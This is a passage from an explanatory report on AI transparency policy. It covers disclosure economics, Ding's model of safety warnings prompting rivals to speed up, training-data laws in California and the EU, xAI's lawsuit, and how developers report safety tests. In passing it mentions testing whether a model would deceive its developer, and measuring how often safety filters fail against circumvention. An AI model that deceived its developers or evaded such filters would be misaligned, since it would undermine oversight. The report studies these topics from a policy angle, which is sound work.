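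Later work has weakened the best-known finding about the cards, which is that they reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. Jin and Leslie had looked at admissions because inspectors might have become more generous once the grades were public. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) repeated the analysis with better data and methods and found that the result did not hold. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the grading began, and the paper found the same apparent effect in other southern counties, none of which had changed their grading. The rise in scores may still reflect cleaner kitchens, but the hospital figures no longer support that.

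The county had also provided most of what unraveling requires. It ran the inspections, put the results in a standard format and gave every restaurant a card at no extra charge. AI developers mostly design and run their own safety tests and choose how to present the results, so voluntary disclosure will probably work less well for AI than it did for restaurants.

### Which reasons for secrecy are good ones

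Trade secrets, security and dangerous technical detail can all justify keeping information from the public. They seldom justify keeping it from a regulator, or from an outside assessor who has agreed to confidentiality. Companies also withhold a lot of information from everyone because they fear lawsuits or embarrassment, which are poor justifications.

The case for trade secrets is strongest for training methods. A developer may spend a great deal finding out how to filter and mix its data, and a competitor that read the recipe could skip the failed experiments. This reason hardly applies to disclosure to a regulator, which does not sell models. An assessor might also work for a competitor, or its staff might later join one, so disclosure to assessors calls for careful contracts. Companies also describe as proprietary some information that would help a competitor very little. For example,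 another developer would probably gain little from knowing the hourly pay of Anthropic's crowd workers. Secrets also lose value over time, so a data recipe that deserves protection when a model is released may not deserve it three models later.

Dangerous technical detail is different because the harm from disclosing it does not depend on competition. If a developer finds in testing that a model can design a working attack on a power grid, publishing the design would be reckless and irreversible. The government specialists who have to judge the developer's claim may still need to see the design. Most other people need to know only that the developer ran the test, roughly how it was set up, and how serious the result was. The danger therefore does not justify leaving out the whole test.

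Security often justifies a delay. If a developer finds a flaw in widely used software, it makes sense to tell the software's maintainers first and the public after the flaw is fixed. Details of a company's own defences can stay secret for longer, because they would help anyone trying to steal a model or get around its safeguards. Regulators can also be careless with files, and each extra copy adds to the risk of theft. That may be a reason to have assessors read the material on the company's premises, but not to refuse them access. Under California's SB 53, companies can redact information for several of these reasons.

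A company's lawyers may worry more about regulators than about the public, since regulators can impose fines. A bad test result can become evidence that the company knew of a danger. A list of training data sources can also be used in court, as copyright owners have sued developers over training data. These legal risks are costs of disclosure in Verrecchia's sense. But someone harmed by a product may need this information to get compensation, and the company's wish to avoid paying does not justify withholding it.

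Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, find that companies disclose less good news when they can be sued for concealing bad news. Presumably investors then find silence more reassuring, so a company has less need to prove that it is doing well. Marinovic and Varas still think that stricter law can be an efficient way to get information into markets, particularly when the information would help competitors.

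Protecting a company's reputation is the weakest justification for withholding information, though one concern is fair. A developer that tests thoroughly will find more problems than one that barely tests, and a newspaper comparing the two may make the careful company look worse. Companies can address this by publishing what the test covered along with the result. Withholding results from a regulator protects a company no better than explaining them would, since a competent regulator can tell a thorough test from a superficial one.

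Confidential disclosure also helps with the problem Dye identified. An assessor who has seen the files can confirm in public that a company ran a certain test, without giving the result. Readers then know that the company has a result, and can draw inferences from its silence about it.

### When a warning also helps a rival

A disclosure can harm the company even if it leaves out the technical detail. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing, a programme to help defenders repair the affected systems. The warning was useful to the people who maintain that software, but other developers also learned from it that Anthropic had a model that could find such flaws. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based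 marketing".

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a laboratory finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous ability and either warns the public or stays silent. A rival then decides whether to bring forward its next large investment in research. A warning gives the rival a reason to hold back, because it confirms that the danger is real. It also gives the rival a reason to hurry, because dangerous abilities turn up more often in advanced projects, so the warning suggests that the laboratory may be ahead.

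The model uses these symbols:

- *q* is the share of advanced laboratories among those that have found a danger.
- *u* is the rival's tipping point. Speeding up pays if the chance that the warning came from an advanced laboratory is greater than *u*.
- *K_H* is what an advanced laboratory loses if the rival speeds up, and *K_L* is what a less advanced one loses. *K_H* is larger because an advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead.
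- *b* is the laboratory's gain from warning. It consists of the lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, plus any outside reward.
- *k* is the laboratory's cost of preparing the warning, for instance by checking the evidence and removing sensitive details. It is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to *C*.
- *x* is the probability that the rival speeds up after a warning.

A laboratory warns if its gain, *b*, exceeds its preparation cost, *k*, plus its expected loss to the rival. The expected loss is *K_H x* for an advanced laboratory and *K_L x* for the others. Since *k* is equally likely to take any value from 0 to *C*, advanced laboratories warn with probability (*b* − *K_H x*)/*C* and the others with probability (*b* − *K_L x*)/*C*.

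This example sets *q* = 0.6, *u* = 0.4, *K_L* = 1, *K_H* = 2 and *C* = 5, and starts with *b* = 1.4. If the rival ignored every warning, both kinds of laboratory would warn equally often. Advanced laboratories would then send 60% of the warnings, which is above the 40% tipping point, so the rival would want to speed up. If the rival always sped up, an advanced laboratory would lose 2 by warning and gain only 1.4, so none would warn. The rival would then have no reason to speed up. In the stable outcome, which lies between these two cases, exactly 40% of warnings come from advanced laboratories and the rival is indifferent between speeding up and not.

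Ding shows that in this range *x* equals *b* divided by a threshold, *K_H* + (1 − *q*)*u*(*K_H* − *K_L*)/(*q* − *u*). With these numbers the threshold is 2.8, so the rival speeds up after half of the warnings. The table compares this case with one where the gain from warning is larger, *b* = 2.1, perhaps because of a government reward. The counts are for a hypothetical 1,000 laboratories that have found a danger, 600 of them advanced.

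| | *b* = 1.4 | *b* = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that warn | 8% (48) | 12% (72) |
| Other laboratories that warn | 18% (72) | 27% (108) |
| Share of warnings from advanced laboratories | 40% | 40% |
| Warnings after which the rival speeds up | 50% (60) | 75% (135) |

In both columns, the advanced laboratories, whose warnings might matter most, stay silent more often than the others. The larger reward produces 50% more warnings, but the rival speeds up more than twice as often. A government that counted the warnings and checked their quality would think its reward was working well, because it would see more warnings from the same mix of laboratories.

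Whether the extra warnings make anyone safer also depends on how much defenders' response lowers the chance of an accident and how much a hurrying rival raises it. Suppose the response cuts the chance by 3 percentage points and a hurrying rival adds 5. At *b* = 1.4, the rival hurries half the time and adds 2.5 points on average, so a warning still reduces the risk. At *b* = 2.1, the rival adds 3.75 points on average, so the average warning increases the risk. Ding proves that this cannot happen if the laboratory's only gain from warning is a lower risk of an accident that both companies would suffer, because such a laboratory has no reason to warn unless the warning reduces the risk. Outside rewards, including good publicity, remove this guarantee. A confidential route to defenders can help. In a different numerical example, Ding finds that adding one cuts the rival's response to public warnings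 from 61% to 8%.

This model is theoretical, and its numbers illustrate the mechanism without measuring any real laboratory. Some results also depend on the assumptions. The share of warnings from advanced laboratories stays at exactly 40% only because the model has a single rival with a single tipping point. With varied rivals, the share would rise a little. If the advanced laboratory were too far ahead to catch, news of its progress would discourage the rival instead.

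The Mythos case doesn't show whether a safety warning leads competitors to rush their research. OpenAI expanded its programme of vetted access for cyber defenders a week after Anthropic's announcement, but that programme had been running since February, and giving defenders more access is not the same as speeding up research. Ding concludes that public records can't show whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. Anthropic also published benchmark results with its warning, so competitors had less need to infer the model's abilities from the warning itself. There is better evidence that news of progress can prompt a rival to act. OpenAI reported that it had started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere, although it was responding to news about mathematics rather than a safety warning.

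Bad news about a competitor can also slow an industry down. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration ended a reporting exemption for some medical devices and released 6 million previously withheld reports of adverse events. *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation* (Kao and Cunningham, 2026) finds that innovation in the affected markets then fell by 17%, mainly because of what companies learned about one another's products. Companies probably took the reports of injured patients as a sign that the market was less attractive than it had looked. A report that a competitor's AI model can break into computers would instead suggest that the model is very capable, so disclosures of dangerous abilities may affect rivals quite differently from disclosures of AI failures.

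### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

One response to companies withholding information is a law that requires them to disclose what they know. Such a law depends on companies running tests in the first place, but it can make a test less valuable to the company that pays for it.

Forcing companies to disclose their test results can remove their incentive to test. In the market where half the companies have no result, a company that tests can reveal a good result and hide a bad one. Its product sells for 58.6 on average, against 41.4 for a company that hasn't tested, so the test is worth 17.2. If a law forces every company to disclose any result it has, silence means only that a company hasn't tested, and buyers pay 50 for its product. A company that tests sells at its true quality, which is also 50 on average. The test is then worth nothing to the company, and nobody will run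 it if it costs anything.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyses a fuller version, in which companies set their own prices and some can test more cheaply than others. Testing is still worth something to a company under compulsory disclosure, because it can adjust its price to the result, but it is worth less than under voluntary disclosure. Voluntary disclosure therefore leads companies to collect more information, while compulsory disclosure makes better use of the information they already have, so either can be better for society. The choice makes no difference if companies must compensate customers for all harm regardless of fault, because customers then have no reason to worry about the risk. That exception is unlikely to help much with AI, since the people harmed may not be customers and the largest harms could exceed what any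 company can pay.

In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) conclude that when testing is free, a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is compulsory. Under voluntary disclosure, buyers assume that a silent seller has tested and is hiding the result, so the seller may as well test and publish. Under compulsory disclosure, a silent seller must not have tested, so buyers have less reason to think badly of it. In a 2026 paper that Ding cites, Friehe and Schulte examine how observability, product liability and correlated risks affect the comparison between the two regimes.

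Punishment can discourage testing in the same way. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) opens with the example of OpenAI, which promised a fifth of its computing resources to a team working on long-term risks, did not deliver them and later disbanded the team. In the paper's model, a company divides its resources between building a product and looking for harms, and the more it puts into looking for harms, the less likely it is to succeed. The regulator can act only after the product is on sale, and can fine the company only for a harm that someone has proved.

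If the expected harm is moderate, the regulator leaves a product with unknown harms on the market. The company then has no reason to look for harms, because finding one would only bring a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans the product unless someone establishes the harm, and then sets a fine that takes all the profit, so the company again gains nothing by looking. Figueroa and colleagues find that a regulator can restore the incentive to look by limiting fines for severe harms, or by having the power to ban a product without proof even when the expected harm is small. Limiting fines is lenient toward dangerous products, and the power to ban without proof will keep some safe products off the market.

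Their model only partly fits AI. They have in mind products such as asbestos, which a company cannot easily change after learning that they are harmful. An AI developer that finds a problem can often retrain its AI model or add a filter, and would usually prefer to do so before customers find the problem themselves. Developers also need many tests to build a product that works, so a duty to disclose is unlikely to stop them from measuring how well a model writes software. It is more likely to discourage tests with no commercial use, such as those that check whether a model would help someone make a weapon or would deceive its developer.

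The danger that compulsory disclosure will discourage companies from investigating also varies with the type of information. *Optimal Disclosure Mandate in Supply Chains* (Wong, Yang and Zhukov, 2024) finds that when a company doesn't already know about the harm its suppliers do, the most evidence emerges if it can investigate in private and choose what to publish. When it does know, open investigation and compulsory disclosure work better. An AI developer already knows how much computing power it used and which companies it bought data from, so a law can require those facts with little risk of discouraging investigation. But it may not know whether its model can design a pathogen until it has studied the question for months, and a requirement to publish the answer could discourage it from doing so.

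Repealing the legal duty to disclose would not entirely remove the incentive to test too little. Lee points out in *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk* that a seller may do so because it fears a whistle-blower will leak a bad result. A company that expects leaks is in much the same position as one with a legal duty to disclose.

Polinsky and Shavell accept that legally requiring companies to run tests, as well as disclose the results, would solve the problem if governments could regulate testing perfectly. It would also remove the cover that Dye described, because no company could plausibly claim to have no results. But regulators don't know enough to specify every useful test. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke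 is toxic. AI models change faster than bicycles and mattresses, so a regulator would have to revise its list of tests every few months, and would depend on developers to learn what the list was missing. Developers would also decide how much effort to put into each test. A team that spends two days looking for a dangerous ability can meet a requirement to test for it, but is much less likely to find anything than a team that spends two months.

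## Disclosure about how systems are built

Developers know what data and computing power they used to train their models, and California and the European Union now require them to publish some information about the data. They still disclose less about what goes into their models than about almost any other subject.

The table shows the points that the 13 companies in the 2025 Stanford index, by Wan and colleagues, earned on four topics.

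| Topic (points available) | Fullest disclosure | Partial disclosure | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the developer acquired its data (12) | IBM 12, AI21 Labs 11 | Writer 7; Google and Meta 4; Anthropic 3; Alibaba, Amazon and DeepSeek 2; OpenAI 1 | Midjourney, Mistral, xAI |
| Computing power and energy (9) | IBM 9, Writer 9 | DeepSeek 4; AI21 Labs and Meta 2; Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI 1 | Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI |
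| Size and design of the model (4) | IBM 4 | AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Writer 3; Anthropic 1 | Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI |
| Rules of behaviour, system prompts and visible reasoning (4) | AI21 Labs, Anthropic and IBM 4 | Amazon, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI 3; Alibaba and Writer 2; Midjourney 1 | Mistral |

### Training data

Developers train models on public web pages, ready-made data sets, licensed material, their users' conversations, work they pay people to produce, and synthetic data generated by other models. A full disclosure would list the main sources of each kind and the amount of data from each. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although journalists have reported licensing deals by several other companies. Eight of the 13 companies published nothing about the size, languages or subjects of their data.

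Most large developers list categories of training data rather than specific sources. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the summaries that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic posted to comply with California's training-data law, AB 2013. OpenAI's summary repeats the general categories from its o3 system card and adds synthetic data. It covers nearly every kind of source but names no specific one. Google wrote one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from Search and YouTube to Gemini. It says the data sets "may include or reference material" under copyright, and that some contain personal information. Anthropic's summary is the most detailed of the three and gives some information about how the company acquires and processes data.

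Companies explain how to opt out of data use more readily than what happens to user data they have already used. Wan and colleagues found that the privacy policies of Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI don't say whether a user's request for deletion also removes the data from the training set. Anthropic also didn't say how a deletion request affects models already in training.

Paid human labour gets the least attention from lawmakers. The Stanford index covers workers' pay, location and protections, but neither AB 2013 nor the EU's rules on training data require companies to disclose them. Shen and colleagues want laws to require this disclosure, and cite press investigations of Kenyan workers who did traumatic labelling work without job security. Outsiders can't learn what workers earn by studying the model, so the evidence has to come from the company, its suppliers or the workers.

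### Computing power and energy

Nine of the 13 companies disclosed who provided their computing power, but seven of them said they own it. Only IBM and Writer said how much they used, either for the final training run or for the whole project including experiments. DeepSeek described its hardware, the length of the run and how it divided its computing power among teams.

IBM and Writer also published what their models cost. IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for trial runs to choose settings, $2 million for the final pre-training run and $2 million for later training. Writer put its cost at $7–8 million, of which about $6 million was for computing power. By IBM's figures, the final pre-training run took a fifth of the money, so a developer that discloses only the computing power for its final run may leave out most of the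 resources it used.

Ten companies disclosed none of the key environmental information about training, namely its energy use, carbon emissions and water use. The exceptions were IBM, Writer and Meta. Meta's model card for Llama 4 estimates emissions of 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, which Wan and colleagues compare to the annual electricity use of 268 American homes. The card also gives a figure of zero, because Meta matches its electricity use with purchases of renewable energy. Someone interested in the load on local power grids needs the first figure. Some other companies publish the energy used by an average query but not the number of queries, so nobody can calculate the total. Their figure also excludes training.

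In 2024, AI21 Labs reported that training its model took 6 × 10²³ calculations and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, with carbon emissions of 2 to 300 tons. No law required it to repeat these figures in 2025, and it dropped them, though it still earned 11 of the 12 points for data acquisition that year. The emissions range was too wide to be much use. By the conversion Wan and colleagues used for Meta, it runs from a fraction of one home's electricity to that of about 40 homes. The energy range was narrow enough to compare with other models, but without new figures, customers couldn't tell whether Jamba 1.6, the 2025 flagship, had taken more energy to train than the old model.

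### Architecture, system prompts and rules of behaviour

A model's architecture is the arrangement of its parts, and its size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the values set during training. Only the five companies that release their models' weights published a detailed description of their architecture. Anyone who downloads the weights can work out much of the design, so these descriptions revealed little more. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI didn't publish even all the basic facts. IBM was the only company to release code that lets outsiders train its model as well as run it.

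Companies are much more open about how they want their models to behave than about computing power or data. On average they earned 67% of the points for disclosing this, against 26% for computing power and 15% for the properties of their data. OpenAI, for example, publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec, though it keeps its system prompts private. Companies probably gain less from secrecy about model behavior, because published rules reveal nothing about copyrighted sources and users can often extract a chatbot's system prompt anyway.

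These documents give users a standard to cite when they complain. If a chatbot flatters a user and the developer's rules forbid flattery, the user can call the flattery a fault rather than a matter of taste. But the rules don't show how often the model follows them. A published system prompt also covers only the developer's own product. If a hospital drafts its letters with another firm's software, that software runs on that firm's prompt, which patients will probably never see.

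### Two laws on training data

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data before they offer a system to Californians, even for free. The law covers systems released since January 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics that a summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the data sets, the number of data points (which can be given as a range), the dates of collection, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted material.

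The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a six-page template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The template has sections on public data sets, private data sets, scraped web pages, user data and synthetic data. Developers must also describe how they respect opt-outs from text and data mining and how they remove illegal content. For scraped data, large developers must list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken, which is far more specific than anything in AB 2013. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones.

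OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have all posted summaries under California's AB 2013. In Europe, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search found five summaries by 12 January 2026. None came from a major provider, although many of these companies had released updated models by then. The EU could not impose fines until 2 August 2026, so the count covers a period when companies faced no penalty for failing to publish. The EU's demand for more detail may also have contributed to the low count. A few general paragraphs can satisfy AB 2013, at least for now, but the EU template requires developers to list websites.

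Shen and colleagues argue that disclosure laws of this kind fail in three ways: the facts they require companies to disclose don't match the laws' goals, the duty to disclose isn't adequately enforced, and publishing the facts doesn't change what companies do.

### Goals and the facts they require

Shen and colleagues distinguish descriptions of data from access to it. A description covers what the data contains and how the developer got it. Access may mean a search tool that reports whether a given document is in the data, a sample of the data, or all of it. AB 2013 and the EU template require only descriptions, but some of the goals behind these laws can't be met without access.

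Suppose a developer publishes a summary saying that it trained its model on public web pages, licensed books and news, user conversations and synthetic data, and that some of this data is under copyright or contains personal information. The table shows what three readers would learn from the summary.

| Reader | Question | What the reader needs | What the summary provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novelist | Did the developer use my book, and where did it get the copy? | A search of the training data for the book's text, and the source of the copy | Books are among the data |
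| A privacy regulator | Did the developer collect personal data lawfully? | When, how and from whom it collected the data, whether people consented, and access to the data to check | Some personal information is present |
| A researcher studying bias | Which groups does the data under-represent? | A large random sample, or the whole data set | The kinds of source, without proportions |

The novelist gains the least, since she could have guessed that books were in the data. The EU template would help her a little more if a website had posted her book and the developer had listed that site among its largest sources, but she still would not know whether the developer had taken her book from the site. The regulator gains more, because it can use the summary to decide which company to question and then demand documents under privacy law.

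Even with the whole data set, a researcher might not be able to tell whether a model is biased. Shen and colleagues regard representative data as neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. A developer can compensate for unbalanced data by giving more weight to under-represented groups during training, or by correcting the model afterwards. Researchers will often learn more about how a model treats patients from different groups by testing its answers.

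AB 2013 is weak partly because its supporters wanted so many things from it. One committee of the California legislature wanted consumers to make informed purchases. Another hoped to reduce bias, false answers, and privacy and copyright problems. The California Labor Federation was worried about employers using AI to judge workers. Industry groups objected that the bill was vague and threatened trade secrets, and legislators responded by changing "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary" and exact counts to general ranges. The final law mentions most of these concerns but requires too little detail to resolve them.

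The EU's narrower stated aim is to help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright owners, exercise their rights. But Blankvoort and colleagues point out that the Commission has not explained how to judge whether a training-data summary is good enough. They drew up 242 checks, including whether the information is clear, complete and easy to find. Until the AI Office, the EU body that enforces these rules, adopts a standard, developers can dispute what the law means by a "sufficiently detailed" summary.

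### Publishing something, and publishing the truth

To enforce a disclosure law, an official has to establish that a company published something and then that it is true. Shen and colleagues use American food labels, which many advocates treat as a model for AI, to illustrate the difficulty. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their content of vitamins A and C. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, both later stopped checking labels by random sampling. From 1998 to 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

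Laboratories can test food, but no comparable test can establish what a model learned from. A model may have trained on a novel without reproducing a sentence of it, so failing to extract the text doesn't prove the model wasn't trained on it. Extracting the text isn't conclusive either, since models can complete passages word for word that were not in their training data. An official would usually need to see the data itself, and would still have to decide whether a paraphrase or a translation counts as the same work.

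California is poorly equipped to check companies' disclosures or punish violations. AB 2013 names no enforcement agency, sets no standard format and does not mention audits. The state would probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law, which lets the attorney general seek up to $2,500 per violation. Shen and colleagues see no clear path to enforcement, but Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor compliance and enforce the law, so California may do more than they expected. The EU has a template, a responsible office and fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, so it is much better placed to punish a company that publishes no summary, though it has no easy way to detect false statements in one.

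A copyright case against Meta suggests how hard it is to verify a company's disclosures, even with a court's help. Meta said it had used only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period to train its AI. The judge told Meta's lawyer that this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The judge's doubt doesn't prove the figure was wrong. But the publishers' lawyers could question Meta about its records before a judge, and nobody examines a summary on a company's website that closely.

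Shen and colleagues recommend that legislators give one agency the main responsibility, fund it properly and set penalties in proportion to the violation. They also advise against requiring disclosure of facts that nobody can verify, unless the law creates a way to check them. If regulators had only the model to examine, that advice would rule out some useful questions, such as how much data workers earn. Payroll records and complaints from workers would be a better way to check the answers.

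### Why breaking the rule can be cheaper

Legal liability makes it riskier for companies to disclose honestly where their training data came from. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by authors over its use of their books. The judge had held that training on books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. The remaining dispute was about how the company had acquired its data, which a full disclosure of sources would reveal.

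The penalties for not disclosing are small next to that $1.5 billion. California would have to prove 600,000 violations of AB 2013, at $2,500 each, to reach the same amount. The total would depend on whether a court counted a missing summary once or once for every user. The EU's maximum penalty is more serious, at 3% of annual turnover, or $300 million for a developer with a turnover of $10 billion.

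A company's lawyers might compare the expected cost of disclosing with the expected cost of staying silent. Suppose that publishing a frank list of sources would raise the chance of having to pay a $1.5 billion settlement by 2 percentage points. The expected cost of obeying is then $30 million, far more than a single $2,500 penalty, even if that penalty is certain. Under the EU rules, the same developer would save money by staying silent unless it thought the chance of the maximum fine was above 10%. A company may still obey because it fears bad publicity or wants good relations with the regulator.

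Privacy law creates a similar incentive. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover for the most serious violations, so a developer that admitted to collecting personal data unlawfully could face a larger fine than one that published no summary.

Private lawsuits under AB 2013 are unlikely to change what companies disclose. Someone who sues under the Unfair Competition Law has to show that the missing disclosure, not the training itself, caused them a financial loss. A successful plaintiff can obtain only an injunction or restitution, so an author with a good copyright claim will normally bring that claim instead.

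Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer might rationally decide not to comply. In California, the large companies have mostly found it easier to comply in general terms. A statement that data sets "may include" copyrighted material formally satisfies the law but gives an author almost no new evidence. Stronger penalties for publishing nothing would not affect a company that publishes such a statement. California would have to require more specific answers or punish vague ones.

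Secrecy gives developers limited protection, because copyright owners who sue can obtain evidence through the court. In one case against OpenAI, the court let them inspect training data. Secrecy mainly protects a developer from people who don't yet know they have a claim. The size of the legal risk is also uncertain. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that in June 2026, 13 authors asked to appeal a ruling that Meta's training on their work was fair use, arguing that judges had already disagreed on the question. In October, a judge hearing music publishers' claims over song lyrics called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. If higher courts decide that training on lawfully acquired work is fair use, developers will have less reason to hide what they licensed or bought, but just as much reason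 to hide pirated copies.

### From publication to conduct

Even a true and detailed summary of training data changes nothing unless somebody acts on it. Shen and colleagues write that for disclosure to work, readers must understand the information and have an alternative to choose, and their choices must push the company toward the conduct lawmakers wanted. They doubt that ordinary consumers can do much with these summaries. American home buyers receive up to 50 disclosure forms with a federal home loan, yet the forms have not curbed predatory lending.

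Customers also have few alternatives. If every model that writes good news articles has trained on copyrighted journalism, a customer who objects can only stop using such models. This is a serious problem for AB 2013, which relies heavily on consumers. A customer who reads the summaries from Google and OpenAI will learn that both use personal information and material from across the public internet, but will have no basis for preferring either.

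Companies may also respond in ways that lawmakers didn't intend. After the United States required labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, since a company faces less risk from declaring too much than too little. A developer can similarly protect itself by saying that its data may contain everything the law requires developers to disclose. It could also list thousands of sources in no useful order.

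The EU template is more likely to change companies' conduct because it informs people who have legal rights to enforce. If a developer describes its opt-out policy in enough detail, the owner of a website that forbids scraping can compare that description with the site's server logs and complain if they don't match. Shen and colleagues also suggest writing disclosures for journalists, academics and non-profits, who can interpret them for everyone else. These groups could do more with the EU's standard form than with California's summaries, which each company writes in its own way and posts on its own website.

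### xAI's challenge to the California law

xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It argues that the law forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, takes its trade secrets without compensation, and is too vague. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its claim that training data sets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". California replies that the law calls only for general descriptions and that xAI has not identified a single secret it would have to reveal. The company's own summary supports the state on this point. Like OpenAI's, it names broad groups of data, such as public internet data and third-party material.

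On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they give buyers and sellers information about a product (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). He applied "intermediate scrutiny", which requires the state to show that the law serves a substantial interest. That test is more demanding than the one courts have traditionally used for disclosure rules. Lawfare notes that he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its free-speech claim.

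The Ninth Circuit federal appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November. For now, the California law remains in force, including against xAI. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law temporarily, but the legal test the judges choose could affect many other laws. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers fear a broad ruling for xAI would also endanger state laws on safety disclosure, though opponents of the suit think that outcome unlikely.

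The case also makes AB 2013 harder to improve. California defends the law as useful to consumers, while xAI argues that it really benefits xAI's competitors. The vaguer the summaries are, the harder it is for California to show that they help anyone. If legislators required named sources and exact quantities, the summaries would be more useful to authors and researchers, but xAI would have a stronger claim that the state was forcing it to reveal trade secrets.

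## Disclosure about safety tests and risk controls

Developers publish more about their safety tests than about their training data. But readers still have trouble interpreting the results, because companies often leave out how hard they tried to get the model to succeed at the tested tasks and what result would have stopped the release.

### From a test to a release decision

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could break into a company's computer network without an expert's help. It builds a practice network, and the model fails in all 20 attempts to break in. The developer reports a score of 0% in the system card, concludes that the model is below its threshold for dangerous hacking ability, and releases the model.

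When a developer tests for hacking, readers also need to know which other dangers it considered and why it left some out. Model cards mostly follow the list of risks in the company's safety framework, so a danger missing from the framework will probably be missing from the card too. The Future of Life Institute criticised xAI for having no data on whether its models could automate AI research, an ability that Anthropic tests for.

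The score of 0% also depends on the design of the test and the number of attempts. The practice network may have been better defended than a typical company's, or the model may have lacked a tool that any real attacker would have. A model that succeeds 14% of the time has about a one-in-20 chance of failing 20 times in a row, so 20 failures are weak evidence against a success rate that high. Ruling out a 1% rate with the same confidence would take about 300 failures in a row.

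Testers call the effort to draw out everything a model can do "elicitation". A developer might give the model one plain instruction, or spend weeks writing better instructions, building tools for it and undoing the training that makes it refuse. Attackers will make some of this effort themselves. If a model breaks into a system in 10% of its attempts, somebody who lets it try ten times has a 65% chance of getting in at least once. Unless a company describes its elicitation, readers can't tell whether a low score means that the model is weak or that the testers gave up early. Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave only limited detail about their methods.

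A developer may also change the model after testing it. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 company survey, Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai said they had released the same version that went through the final safety tests. Google DeepMind selected the answer that it had changed the model and documented all the changes, but added that the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro omitted some "very minor fine-tuning changes". The changes may well have been harmless, but someone who read only the card wouldn't have known about them.

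A threshold is the test result at which a company has promised to act, and it is most meaningful if the company set it before running the test. The institute found that safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, and it urged Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. Some dangers are hard to express as a number, but if a threshold is only a phrase such as "meaningful help", a company that dislikes a result can decide that the phrase doesn't apply.

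If the model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with hacking. If the developer reports only that safeguards are in place, readers can't tell how often the filter fails against people trying to get around it, or whether the developer tested the same filter that customers get.

Companies usually explain their decision to release a model but are less clear about who could have stopped it. According to the institute, OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. The institute found no procedure at xAI connecting a crossed threshold to the release decision. OpenAI also said it has no written policy requiring it to notify outside authorities when a model exceeds the level of risk it considers unacceptable.

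### What outsiders can check

Wan and colleagues found that companies had tested their 2025 flagship models extensively but had mostly given outsiders too little detail to reproduce the results. The lack of detail matters even when a company is honest, because it can still make mistakes. OpenAI found and corrected one in Astra's health-test scores, but outsiders could not have relied on it to do so.

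No company in the index adequately reported how much its training data overlaps with its test questions, not even IBM, which scored 95. If 40 of a test's 200 questions were in the model's training data, and the model answers all 40 correctly and 60% of the other 160, it scores 68%, although it would score only 60% on new questions. Overlap can make a model look more dangerous than it is in a test of dangerous knowledge, but safer than it is in a test of whether it refuses harmful requests, because it may have learned the right response to those particular requests. Only the developer has the training data needed to measure the overlap, but it could publish a percentage for each test without naming its sources.

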